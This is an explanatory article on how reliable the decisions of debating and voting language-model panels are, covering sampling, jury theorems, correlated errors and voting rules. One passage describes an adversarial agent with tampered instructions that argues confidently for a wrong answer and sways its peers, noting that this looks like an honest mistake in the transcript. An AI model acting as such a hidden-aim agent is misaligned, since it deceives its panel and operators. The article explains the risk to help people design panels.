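# Debate and voting among language-model agents: how reliable the group's decisions are, and how they can be manipulated

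## What a group decision by language-model agents is

A language model is a program that continues text, and the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will answer almost any question a user types. A developer can send the same question to one model several times, or to several models, let each of them read the others' replies, and then reduce the replies to a single result by a vote or some other rule. Researchers have studied such groups since about 2023, mostly under the name "multi-agent debate", and in 2026 Microsoft and Perplexity both offer features that put one question to several models. The group's result may not deserve more trust than a single answer, because the members may all make the same mistake or adopt one from another's reply.

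### Why one model gives different answers to the same question

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model is about to write a number, and gives "10" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.3 and "6" a probability of 0.1. Over ten attempts, it will write "8" about three times. Attempts usually diverge earlier, in the reasoning, where choosing one word rather than another commits the model to a different line of working.

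A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 0.1 the software draws "10" 99.9% of the time. Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely options. With a threshold of 0.9, only "10" and "8" would stay in the draw. Even at a temperature of 0, which should give the same answer every time, the answer sometimes varies. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, used the lowest temperature each model allowed and still ran every experiment three times to account for variation between runs.

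Asking a model again is useful because of this variation. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave arithmetic problems to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A single answer was right 81% of the time, and the most common of five answers was right 99% of the time, presumably because the right answers matched and the wrong ones differed from each other. There is no such gain when the samples hardly differ. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took the majority of three samples on legal questions at a temperature of 0.1. For all four models they tried, the majority's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of that of a single plain answer.

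### Agents, panels and the stages of a decision

An agent is one language model together with its instructions, taking part in a group decision. The instructions may cover only the question and the format of the answer, or they may also assign a role. For school mathematics, Choi and colleagues gave five agents the roles of assistant, mathematician, lawyer, economist and programmer. The agents that decide together form a panel. A panel is homogeneous if all its agents run on one model and heterogeneous if they run on different models, but usage varies. Choi and colleagues call their group heterogeneous, although all five agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B. A role changes what the model reads before it answers, but not its training or any gaps the training left.

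The decision itself has up to three stages:

1. Every agent answers the question alone.
2. The agents may then debate, which means that for one or more rounds they read one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own.
3. A decision rule turns the final answers into one result.

Each agent $i$ on a panel of $N$ agents first gives an answer $y_{i,0}$ alone. In round $t$, the agent produces $y_{i,t}$ from the question and the answers of round $t-1$. After $T$ rounds, the decision rule $V$ returns $V(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T})$. When $T = 0$, the middle stage is skipped and the procedure is an independent vote. Anyone who runs a debate of this kind and keeps the first answers can therefore also take an independent vote without generating more answers.

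Most published systems use one of three decision rules, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025): a majority vote, a judge (a further agent that reads the discussion and decides), or consensus, where the discussion continues until nobody disagrees. Each rule needs a fallback, which can matter more than one would expect in a panel of three. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a tie goes to the answer the program counted first. In the software that *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes, a voting panel that runs out of rounds without a decision takes the first agent's solution.

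### The standard protocol, step by step

Most later experiments copy or adapt a procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), by a group at MIT and Google. The group used the same prompts for every task. According to its project page, it used three agents and two rounds to limit the computing required.

A question from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, shows how a group decision works. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) includes it as an example. One party venue charges a flat $200 plus $5 per guest for food. A second venue charges $25 per guest with food included. How many guests make the two cost the same? For n guests, the costs are equal when 200 + 5n = 25n, so n = 10. The tempting mistake is to forget the first venue's food charge and divide 200 by 25, which gives 8.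 The agents' answers below are made up for illustration.

**Independent answers.** Agents A, B and C each receive the question and are asked to explain their reasoning and give the final number in a fixed format that a program can extract. None of them sees another's reply. A answers 10. B and C both forget the food and answer 8. An independent vote would stop here and return 8, by two to one.

In the first round, each agent receives a message that opens "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents" and contains the other two replies in full, including their reasoning. The message includes an instruction to treat these replies as additional information and answer again. Each agent also sees its own previous reply. For example, A reads its own working for 10 and two workings that arrive at 8, while B reads its own 8, C's 8 and A's 10. All three respond at the same time, so none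 has seen another's revision yet.

**Second round.** The same message goes out again, this time with the replies from the first round. The program then counts the final answers.

The prompt does not tell the agents which of them is more reliable, and it does not ask them to agree. What they do with the disagreement is up to the models, and the same starting point can lead to opposite results:

| | A | B | C | Majority |
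|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Good outcome, first round | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Good outcome, second round | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bad outcome, first round | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bad outcome, second round | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The debate goes well if B corrects its answer in response to A's line about the food and C does the same a round later. It goes badly if A abandons its correct answer because the other two agents disagree.

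Papers count rounds differently. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* calls the independent answers round 1 and Wynn and colleagues call them round 0, so "two rounds" can mean one exchange or two. The order of speaking also varies. In *When Order Matters* (2026), the agents speak one after another and each reads everything said so far. Only the first speaker's first answer is independent, so nobody can tell from the transcript how the agents would have voted independently.

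### Four kinds of answer change

From one round to the next, an agent's answer can go four ways, and the two outcomes in the table contain all of them:

- The agent keeps a right answer, as A does in the good outcome.
- It keeps a wrong answer, as B and C do in the bad outcome.
- It changes a wrong answer to the right one. This is a corrective revision, and B and C each make one in the good outcome.
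- It changes a right answer to a wrong one. This is a harmful revision, such as A's move from 10 to 8.

Final accuracy does not show how often agents revised their answers. If a panel makes ten corrective and ten harmful revisions, its average accuracy per agent is the same as if no agent had changed its answer.

Published rates of harmful changes depend on what is counted as harmful and what the rate is a fraction of. Nilayam and colleagues use the same fourfold scheme but count every change that ends in a wrong answer as harmful, including a change from one wrong answer to another. They also report harmful changes as a fraction of all changes, not of all answers. In a panel of three copies of Llama-3.1-70B working on hard competition mathematics, 89% of first-round changes were harmful. But the agents changed their answers only 12% of the time, so harmful changes occurred in 11% of all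 cases, and some of those answers were already wrong. Corrective changes occurred in just over 1%.

A change of answer also does not prove that the other agents caused it. A model that samples its words at random may give a different answer simply because it was asked again. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* accounts for this with a comparison in which a lone agent is asked to double-check its answer instead of being shown other agents' solutions. An agent may also correct its answer without understanding why the new one is right. In the second round of the good outcome, C may have followed the argument about food, or it may have seen that two agents answered ten and adopted their answer.

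### What the inventors hoped for

Du and colleagues called their panel a "society of minds", a phrase that echoes Marvin Minsky's theory that the mind is made of many simple parts. They hoped that agents which criticised one another would reason better and produce fewer hallucinations, or confident false statements. The method suits commercial models because it only requires sending them text, not access to their internal workings. MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* reports that Du also hoped to use the debates as training data, so that models could improve themselves with less human feedback.

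One of their examples shows why debate seemed to offer more than a vote. ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, each gave a wrong answer to a GSM8K problem, then reached the right one after debating. A vote could not have done that, because it can only choose among answers already given. How often debate does this, and how often it instead replaces a good vote with a worse answer, has to be tested, and later researchers have been much less hopeful.

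### What panels do in practice

Most of the research uses question answering, largely because answers are easy to score when the correct one is known. Panels of agents also grade the output of other models. Tillmann describes one system that takes a majority vote when the task is to pick the better text and averages the scores when the task calls for a number. An organisation could use the same arrangement to screen proposals or applications.

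Law and medicine attract interest because mistakes there can have serious consequences. Nguyen and colleagues gave panels an article of Japanese law and a statement, and asked whether the article supports the statement. In one example, the article lets an adult under guardianship buy daily necessities without the purchase being voidable, and the statement says that the guardian may cancel such a purchase, so the correct answer is no. Three agents with different expert roles debated each case. With the model Qwen3-30B, debating until the agents agreed gave 88% accuracy, compared with 81% for a single plain answer. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72% to 65%. Both models are far behind the best of late 2026, as are most models in this literature.

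Commercial products have so far taken up the first stage more than the second. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, announced a feature called Council, which has an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report on the same question. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes alone. Microsoft offers Council through Frontier, its early-access programme, and leaves the choice between the reports to the user. Perplexity launched a similar feature, Model Council, in February 2026; according to the trade site CIOL, it sends each query to three models at once. As described, neither product has the models revise their answers after reading one another's, so the quality of the independent answers matters more to users than the effects of debate.

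AI safety researchers also use "debate" to mean a method in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person, so that each exposes flaws in the other's case. This is meant to help the judge supervise models that may know more than the judge does. The agents in a panel, by contrast, all try to answer the question and decide it among themselves.

### How a panel goes wrong

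Suppose the panel with the party venues returns 8, unanimously. At least three different histories could lie behind that result.

All three agents may have forgotten the food from the start. When agents share an error like this, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Shared errors are common when all the agents run on one model. On questions from professional medicine, the Qwen model that Choi and colleagues tested was right 79% of the time alone. If five such answers went wrong independently, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The actual vote of five was also right 79% of the time.

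Or A may have conformed, dropping the right answer because the others held a different one. Wynn and colleagues ran panels of three on common-sense questions, in ten different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In all ten, accuracy was 0.8 to 8 points lower after debate than with an independent vote, though some of the smaller drops are within the margin of error. They found that agents often switched from right answers to wrong ones in response to their peers' reasoning. An operator who has kept the first answers can tell this case from a shared error, because A's 10 will be in the record.

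The remaining possibility is manipulation, where one member is an adversarial agent, which pursues a hidden aim against the panel's purpose, perhaps because an outsider has tampered with its instructions. Such an agent controls only one vote when three agents vote independently, but in a debate its message reaches every other agent in every round, and it can argue for 8 fluently and confidently. If B is the adversarial agent, the transcript will show A moving from 10 to 8 after reading B's working, just as it would if B had made an honest mistake.

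## Choosing the voters: how many independent opinions a panel holds

If three agents all forget the food charge, an operator learns little more from their three votes than from one. A panel is worth paying for only if its members make different mistakes. An eighteenth-century theorem gives the most accuracy that voting can add when their mistakes differ, and a formula from survey statistics shows how quickly that gain shrinks when members share the same mistakes.

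### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority of jurors is more reliable than one juror. In its modern form, the theorem concerns a question with two possible answers and $N$ voters, each right with probability $p$ independently of the others. If $N$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_N = \sum_{m=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{N-m}$$

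Here $m$ is the number of voters who are right, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing them. Five voters who are each right 70% of the time can produce a right majority in three ways:

- Exactly three are right: $10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 = 0.309$.
- Exactly four are right: $5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 = 0.360$.
- All five are right: $0.7^5 = 0.168$.

The sum is 0.837, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With nine such voters, the majority is right 90% of the time, and the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a right majority only 32% of the time.

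A panel's reliability depends heavily on how far each voter's accuracy exceeds one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that when $N$ voters are each right with probability $p$, the probability of a wrong majority is at most $e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$. Because the exponent squares the margin over one half, a panel whose voters are right 52% of the time needs a hundred times as many members for the same guarantee as one whose voters are right 70% of the time.

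A split vote doesn't by itself mean that something is wrong with the panel, because even a panel that meets every assumption will often split. The five voters above are unanimous only 17% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases.

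### More than two possible answers

When there are many possible answers, most systems return the most common one, even if fewer than half the agents gave it. The right answer then only needs to be more likely than each wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, where a vote over its answers can still pick the right one if the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives.

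Suppose there are four options, and each voter picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. Five independent voters, with ties broken at random, pick the right answer 51% of the time, and a hundred do so about 99% of the time. If the voters are still right 40% of the time but all their mistakes fall on one tempting option, this is the two-answer case again. Five voters are then right 32% of the time, and a hundred almost never. Arithmetic slips tend to scatter across different answers, but many voters will make the same mistake of dividing 200 by 25 if the question seems to call for it.

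The same reasoning explains when it helps to ask one model repeatedly and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The samples for any single question are independent because the software draws each one afresh, so the theorem applies to each question separately. With enough samples, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often to that question. More samples can't raise accuracy beyond the share of questions on which that answer is right. This is why voting helped the model Choi and colleagues used so much in arithmetic but not at all in professional medicine, where most of its mistakes recurred from sample to sample.

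### What error correlation does to a vote

An average accuracy of 70% can therefore mean quite different things for a panel. Take questions with two options and five votes on each:

- If every voter has a 70% chance on every question, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.
- If every voter has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, the majority is right 74.6% of the time.
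- If all voters are certain to be right on 70% of the questions and certain to be wrong on the rest, the majority is right 70% of the time.

These three cases differ in error correlation, which is 0 in the first, 0.19 in the second and 1 in the third. If two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions, both are wrong on 9% of questions when the correlation is 0 and on 17% when it is 0.39. When it is 1, they are wrong on the same 30%.

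A formula from Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, converts the correlation into a number of votes. Kish was dealing with samples of people who resemble one another, where a thousand interviews may carry the information of only a few hundred. Let $e_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ is wrong on a question and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each $e_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of agents has correlation $\rho$. The average error of $k$ agents, $\bar e$, then has variance

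$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right]$$

The first term in the bracket comes from the agents one by one, and the second from the pairs. If the agents were independent, $n$ of them would have an average error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $n$ gives the number of effective votes:

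$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

In practice, $\rho$ is the mean correlation over all pairs. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$, and adding more agents with the same mean correlation cannot raise it above that limit.

| Agents | Correlation 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
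| Ceiling | none | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

The number of effective votes measures how much the votes repeat one another, not how accurate they are. Nine weak models that make different mistakes can have more effective votes than nine strong models that make the same few mistakes, and still give worse answers.

### Nine judges and about two votes

The last column of the table shows a real panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave the same questions to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama 4 models. The models are called judges because developers often use such panels to grade other models' output. In two sets of 1,000 items, each judge decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third set, each judge chose which of two explanations better fitted a pair of observations.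 Every item already had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli counted the most common label as the right answer.

On the first set, the mean correlation between judges' errors was 0.391. At that correlation, the formula gives nine judges $9/(1+8\times0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes, and adding more judges could not raise the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. Five of the nine judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on average.

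To estimate how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently. The simulation drew the nine votes at random 10,000 times per item, using each judge's measured rates of confusing one label with another, calculated separately for easy, medium and hard items.

| | Sentence pairs, first set | Sentence pairs, second set | Explanations |
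|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual accuracy of the vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The vote fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of independent voting. It beat the best single judge only on the first set, by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Shared difficulty, as measured by the three levels, explained only about 7% of the shortfall on that set.

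Human annotators were more independent, with four to six effective votes among ten people. The comparison favours the humans, because the majority of those same people defined the right answer. Some of the judges' shared "errors" are also defensible readings. All nine judges missed 51 items on the first set. Of these, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

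A unanimous panel can still be wrong. The nine judges agreed on 319 items of the first set and were wrong on 9% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would be unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Kohli tried to get more independent votes from the same judges by changing the prompt and the temperature. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 all left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69%.

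More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes also recovered little. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each judge's error rates from the judges' pattern of agreement, without access to the right answers. It closed about a tenth of the shortfall on the explanations and lowered accuracy on both sets of sentence pairs. Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when judges err together, because a judge that shares the common mistake looks reliable. Weights based on measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on the first set and nothing on the others. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed a fifth of the shortfall on a separate test of preferences between two replies, but cut accuracy on the explanations from 88.7% to 86.2%. No weighting can correct an item on which all nine judges are wrong, and a minority with the right answer is hard to identify when its members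 change from item to item.

### Shared mistakes across companies

Using models from different companies did little to reduce correlated errors in Kohli's panel. The two same-family pairs had error correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93.

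Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They used the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, and of 349 models to another 12,000 questions, most with ten options. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the 349-model set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

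Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. On the four-option questions, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often, while a shared company added only 2 points. Models from different companies can still make nearly the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

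This measure captures whether agents choose the same wrong option, while the Kish formula depends only on whether they are wrong on the same questions. If agents are wrong together but choose different wrong options, the right answer may still get the most votes, but not if they choose the same one.

Newer models give similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on Kohli's three kinds of question with 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The count depends on the panel's task. When the aim was to reproduce the full spread of human opinion on each item instead of the majority label, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people drawn at random. The researchers estimate that doubling the panel to 64 similar models would add at most about a tenth of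 a person.

### The best member and the average member

Whether a panel seems accurate depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 models was correct on 84.3%, which would have placed it fifth in the ranking. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

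At least one of the 15 panel members was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore may not support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the collective "knows" the answer but no vote can recover it. The gap between the vote and the best model is better evidence that the panel wasted useful information.

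The 15 models were right 74.6% of the time on average, so the same vote was almost ten points more accurate than a model picked at random. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for such panels. Three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, voted on whether answers to factual questions were correct. On all three question sets, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at a seventh to an eighth of the cost.

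Kohli replies that a panel naturally beats the average judge because individual quirks cancel out, and that beating the best judge is the harder test. This understates the earlier result, because the small panel also beat its own best member on two of the three sets and came just behind Haiku on the third. But those margins were small, and GPT-4 was at a disadvantage, since an instruction not to "overthink" raised its agreement score on one set from 0.63 to 0.73, against the panel's 0.76. Verga and colleagues also found that models tended to be most generous when grading their own answers, which is a reason to mix families in a grading panel even if accuracy doesn't improve.

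Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible panel of three from 30 models and scored them on 356 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The vote beat the panel's strongest member in 10% of panels. This comparison slightly favours the single model, because the model that scores highest on a set of questions has usually had some luck on it. When Kim chose the best member using half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of panels. In the other 81%, an operator who used a test set to choose one model would have done at least as well as with the panel.

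### Different models or repeated samples

Panels get their best results in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared the most common answer among twelve solutions from one model, Qwen3-235B, with the most common answer among four models from different companies that each solved the problem once. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the single model was right 37% of the time and the panel 57%. On 674 olympiad problems, the figures were 65% and 73%. On graduate-level science, the difference was under 3 points and could have been chance.

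Some of that gain might come from the other three models being better than Qwen. Liu reports that mixed panels kept their advantage in tests that matched the members' accuracy, and that four different models beat 32 samples of one. But the comparison is with repeated samples of one model, and a mixed panel can beat those without beating its own strongest member.

Liu's results fit with Kohli's because the tasks differ in how many wrong answers are possible. Competition problems have numerical answers, so models can make many different mistakes, whereas a judge choosing among three labels has only two ways to be wrong. Liu measured how often all the models gave the same wrong answer, which counting votes cannot detect. This never happened on the competition problems, but it happened on 3% of the science questions and 14% of those from MMLU-Pro.

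Repeated samples of one model are the cheaper choice, and they are worth trying where the model's answers vary between attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites a rise in accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on school word problems with 40 samples of PaLM, an older Google model. The gains are smaller with agents that take a series of actions before answering. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a vote over ten runs added 4.4 points for a Llama model, 2 points for Claude and nothing for Gemini.

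### How many agents

Most of the benefit comes from the first few. In 1913 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published experiments in which people pulling together each contributed less as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for something similar in teams of up to 30 agents, mostly small open models. They put the Kish formula to work with a correlation that may change with team size:

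$$\rho_N = cN^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the correlation stays at $c$ and the team's effective size cannot exceed $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

For repeated samples of Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, $\beta$ was 0 and the ceilings were 1.1 and 1.2. On word problems with free numerical answers there was no ceiling, and the fitted curve gives an effective size of about 4.7 for 30 samples. These numbers measure how varied the answers are, so a team in which everyone is right also scores 1, and a low value isn't necessarily bad. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured correlation in correctness instead, they found a ceiling on the word problems too. In their measurements after the agents had debated, mixing three model families raised the ceilings from 1.2 to 1.9 and from 1.2 to 1.8 on the multiple-choice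 sets, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems.

For agents that recheck their own answers before the vote, they recommend using three to five agents where a single agent is right more than half the time, and about ten on harder tasks. They also found that a trial with teams of two, three and five predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12%, so it isn't necessary to run 30 agents to learn whether 30 would help.

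### Picking the members

Taking the five most accurate models turns out to be a poor way to fill a panel of five. Li and colleagues scored every panel of five and of seven from their 32 models, on four sets of questions. In all eight cases, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied in its errors than the panel of top scorers. Replacing at most two members was enough to achieve both, and the best such swaps raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. These swaps replaced some of the strongest models with ones ranked eleventh or lower. The researchers picked and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new questions.

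Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, build a panel one model at a time, choosing each model by how much information the panel's answers would together give about the correct one. A strong model adds little by this standard if it repeats the others' answers. With the same number of model calls, their method beat the alternatives they tried on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews.

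Choosing models for diversity alone is risky. Kim examined five measures that developers use to select diverse models and found that one, the share of questions on which two models are not both right, was almost perfectly correlated with low average accuracy. An operator who maximised it would mostly select weak models.

All of this requires questions from the task with known answers. The test set needn't be large, since Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 items. An operator can first check whether one model is clearly ahead. If so, using that model alone is usually better, and adding votes from weaker models can reduce accuracy. On Kohli's second set of sentence pairs, the full panel was 6.5 points less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best model has to be identified on the task itself, since Qwen3-32B was ahead on the first set. If several models are close,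 three to five of them with low error correlation are worth testing against the best one. An operator with no known answers can't tell which model is best, and so has the strongest reason to use a mixed panel, which protects against having picked a poor model.

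## Turning votes into a decision

The rule for combining the agents' answers can change the result. In the party-venue example, a plain count of the first answers returns 8 by two votes to one. A rule that requires unanimity returns no answer, and one that weights votes by confidence returns 10 if A's confidence is high enough.

### Choices, rankings and approvals

The "majority vote" in most papers is usually a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins. Plurality is the natural default because it needs only the answers the agents have already given, but it ignores everything except their first choices. Ranked rules use more information because each agent reads the candidate solutions and puts them in order.

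Suppose nine agents rank three proposed repairs to a faulty program. Four agents prefer A, then B, then C. Three prefer C, then B, then A. The other two prefer B, then C, then A. The standard rules, as defined by Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, pick three different winners from these ballots:

| Rule | How it counts | Result | Winner |
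|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places only | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Instant runoff | Drops the option with the fewest first places, moves its ballots to their next choice, and repeats | B drops out, then C 5, A 4 | C |
| Borda | With three options, 2 points for first place and 1 for second | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
| Copeland | Compares the options in pairs, with a point for each win and half for a tie | B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 | B |
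| Approval, each agent approving its top two | One point per approval | B 9, C 5, A 4 | B |

Repair A wins under plurality although five of the nine agents rank it last. B is the first choice of only two agents, but nobody ranks it last. Borda and Copeland suit a panel in which the best solution may be many agents' second choice. Under Borda, an option that most agents rank first can also lose. If three agents rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, Borda gives B seven points and A six. With only two options, the first four rules in the table always give the same result.

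Arrow's impossibility theorem proves that no way of combining rankings can meet a short list of fairness conditions. Tillmann infers from it that no optimal decision process for agents exists, but the theorem applies to preferences. When a question has a right answer, an operator can measure which rule finds it most often. Ranked voting rules put all the options in order, which is useful when the first choice turns out to be unworkable. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) built several of these rules into one module for this kind of use.

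Approval voting lets an agent support every solution it finds acceptable, but language models approve too many. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, found that panels using approval voting on general-knowledge questions failed to reach a decision 59% of the time, because agents often approved everything and produced ties. The failure rate was 0.5% with cumulative voting, in which each agent divides up to 25 points among the solutions. Agents can still support several solutions, but points given to one are not available for another.

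The ballot format matters less when one option is clearly ahead. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) simulated a Chicago referendum with 77 agents, each representing one community area. The same policy won whether agents ranked five policies, approved five, or approved as many as they liked, although unlimited approval spread the votes most widely.

### Voting or talking until the agents agree

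A consensus rule can require agreement from all agents, a supermajority of about two thirds, or a simple majority. The argument for consensus is that a solution has to pass checks by several agents, while the argument for voting is that agents can pursue different lines of reasoning until the end.

Kaesberg and colleagues compared four voting rules (simple, ranked, approval and cumulative) with the three consensus thresholds on six sets of questions. Three agents with generated expert roles discussed each question, all running on the same model, either Llama 3 8B or Llama 3 70B. The table shows average scores in percent and omits approval voting because of its ties. "Single" is one agent reasoning step by step.

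| Questions | Single, 8B | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Single, 70B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
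| StrategyQA (several steps of reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

"Voting or Consensus? Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Debate" concludes that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it was 13.2 points better on average with the small model, and that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it was 2.8 points better. The 13.2-point figure is fragile because two thirds of it comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow the prompt under consensus. The larger model had no such trouble, and the advantage disappeared. The remaining advantage comes from the reading test, in which some questions have no answer in the text. Consensus did better on those questions and worse on the rest, so the choice of method for such a test depends on how often the panel should report that there is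 no answer.

The comparison between voting and consensus also changes the length of the discussion. Agents had to talk for three rounds before a vote, whereas consensus could end the discussion at once, and on average voting took 3.4 rounds and consensus 1.4. Extra discussion may itself be harmful. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds before a simple vote from one to ten on StrategyQA, accuracy drifted slightly downwards, apart from a jump at ten. It drifted slightly upwards when they added agents instead. Having agents work more independently helped more than changing the number of rounds or agents. By default, the first agent proposed a solution and the others tended to polish it. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose by about 3 points when every agent first drafted its own solution, and by about 7 points when agents also saw only one another's solutions from the previous round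 and held no discussion.

In a panel of three agents, two (66.7%) are enough for both a majority and a supermajority as Kaesberg and colleagues define them. Agents took almost exactly the same number of rounds under either rule on the general-knowledge questions, and an operator gains nothing by choosing one rule over the other unless the panel is larger.

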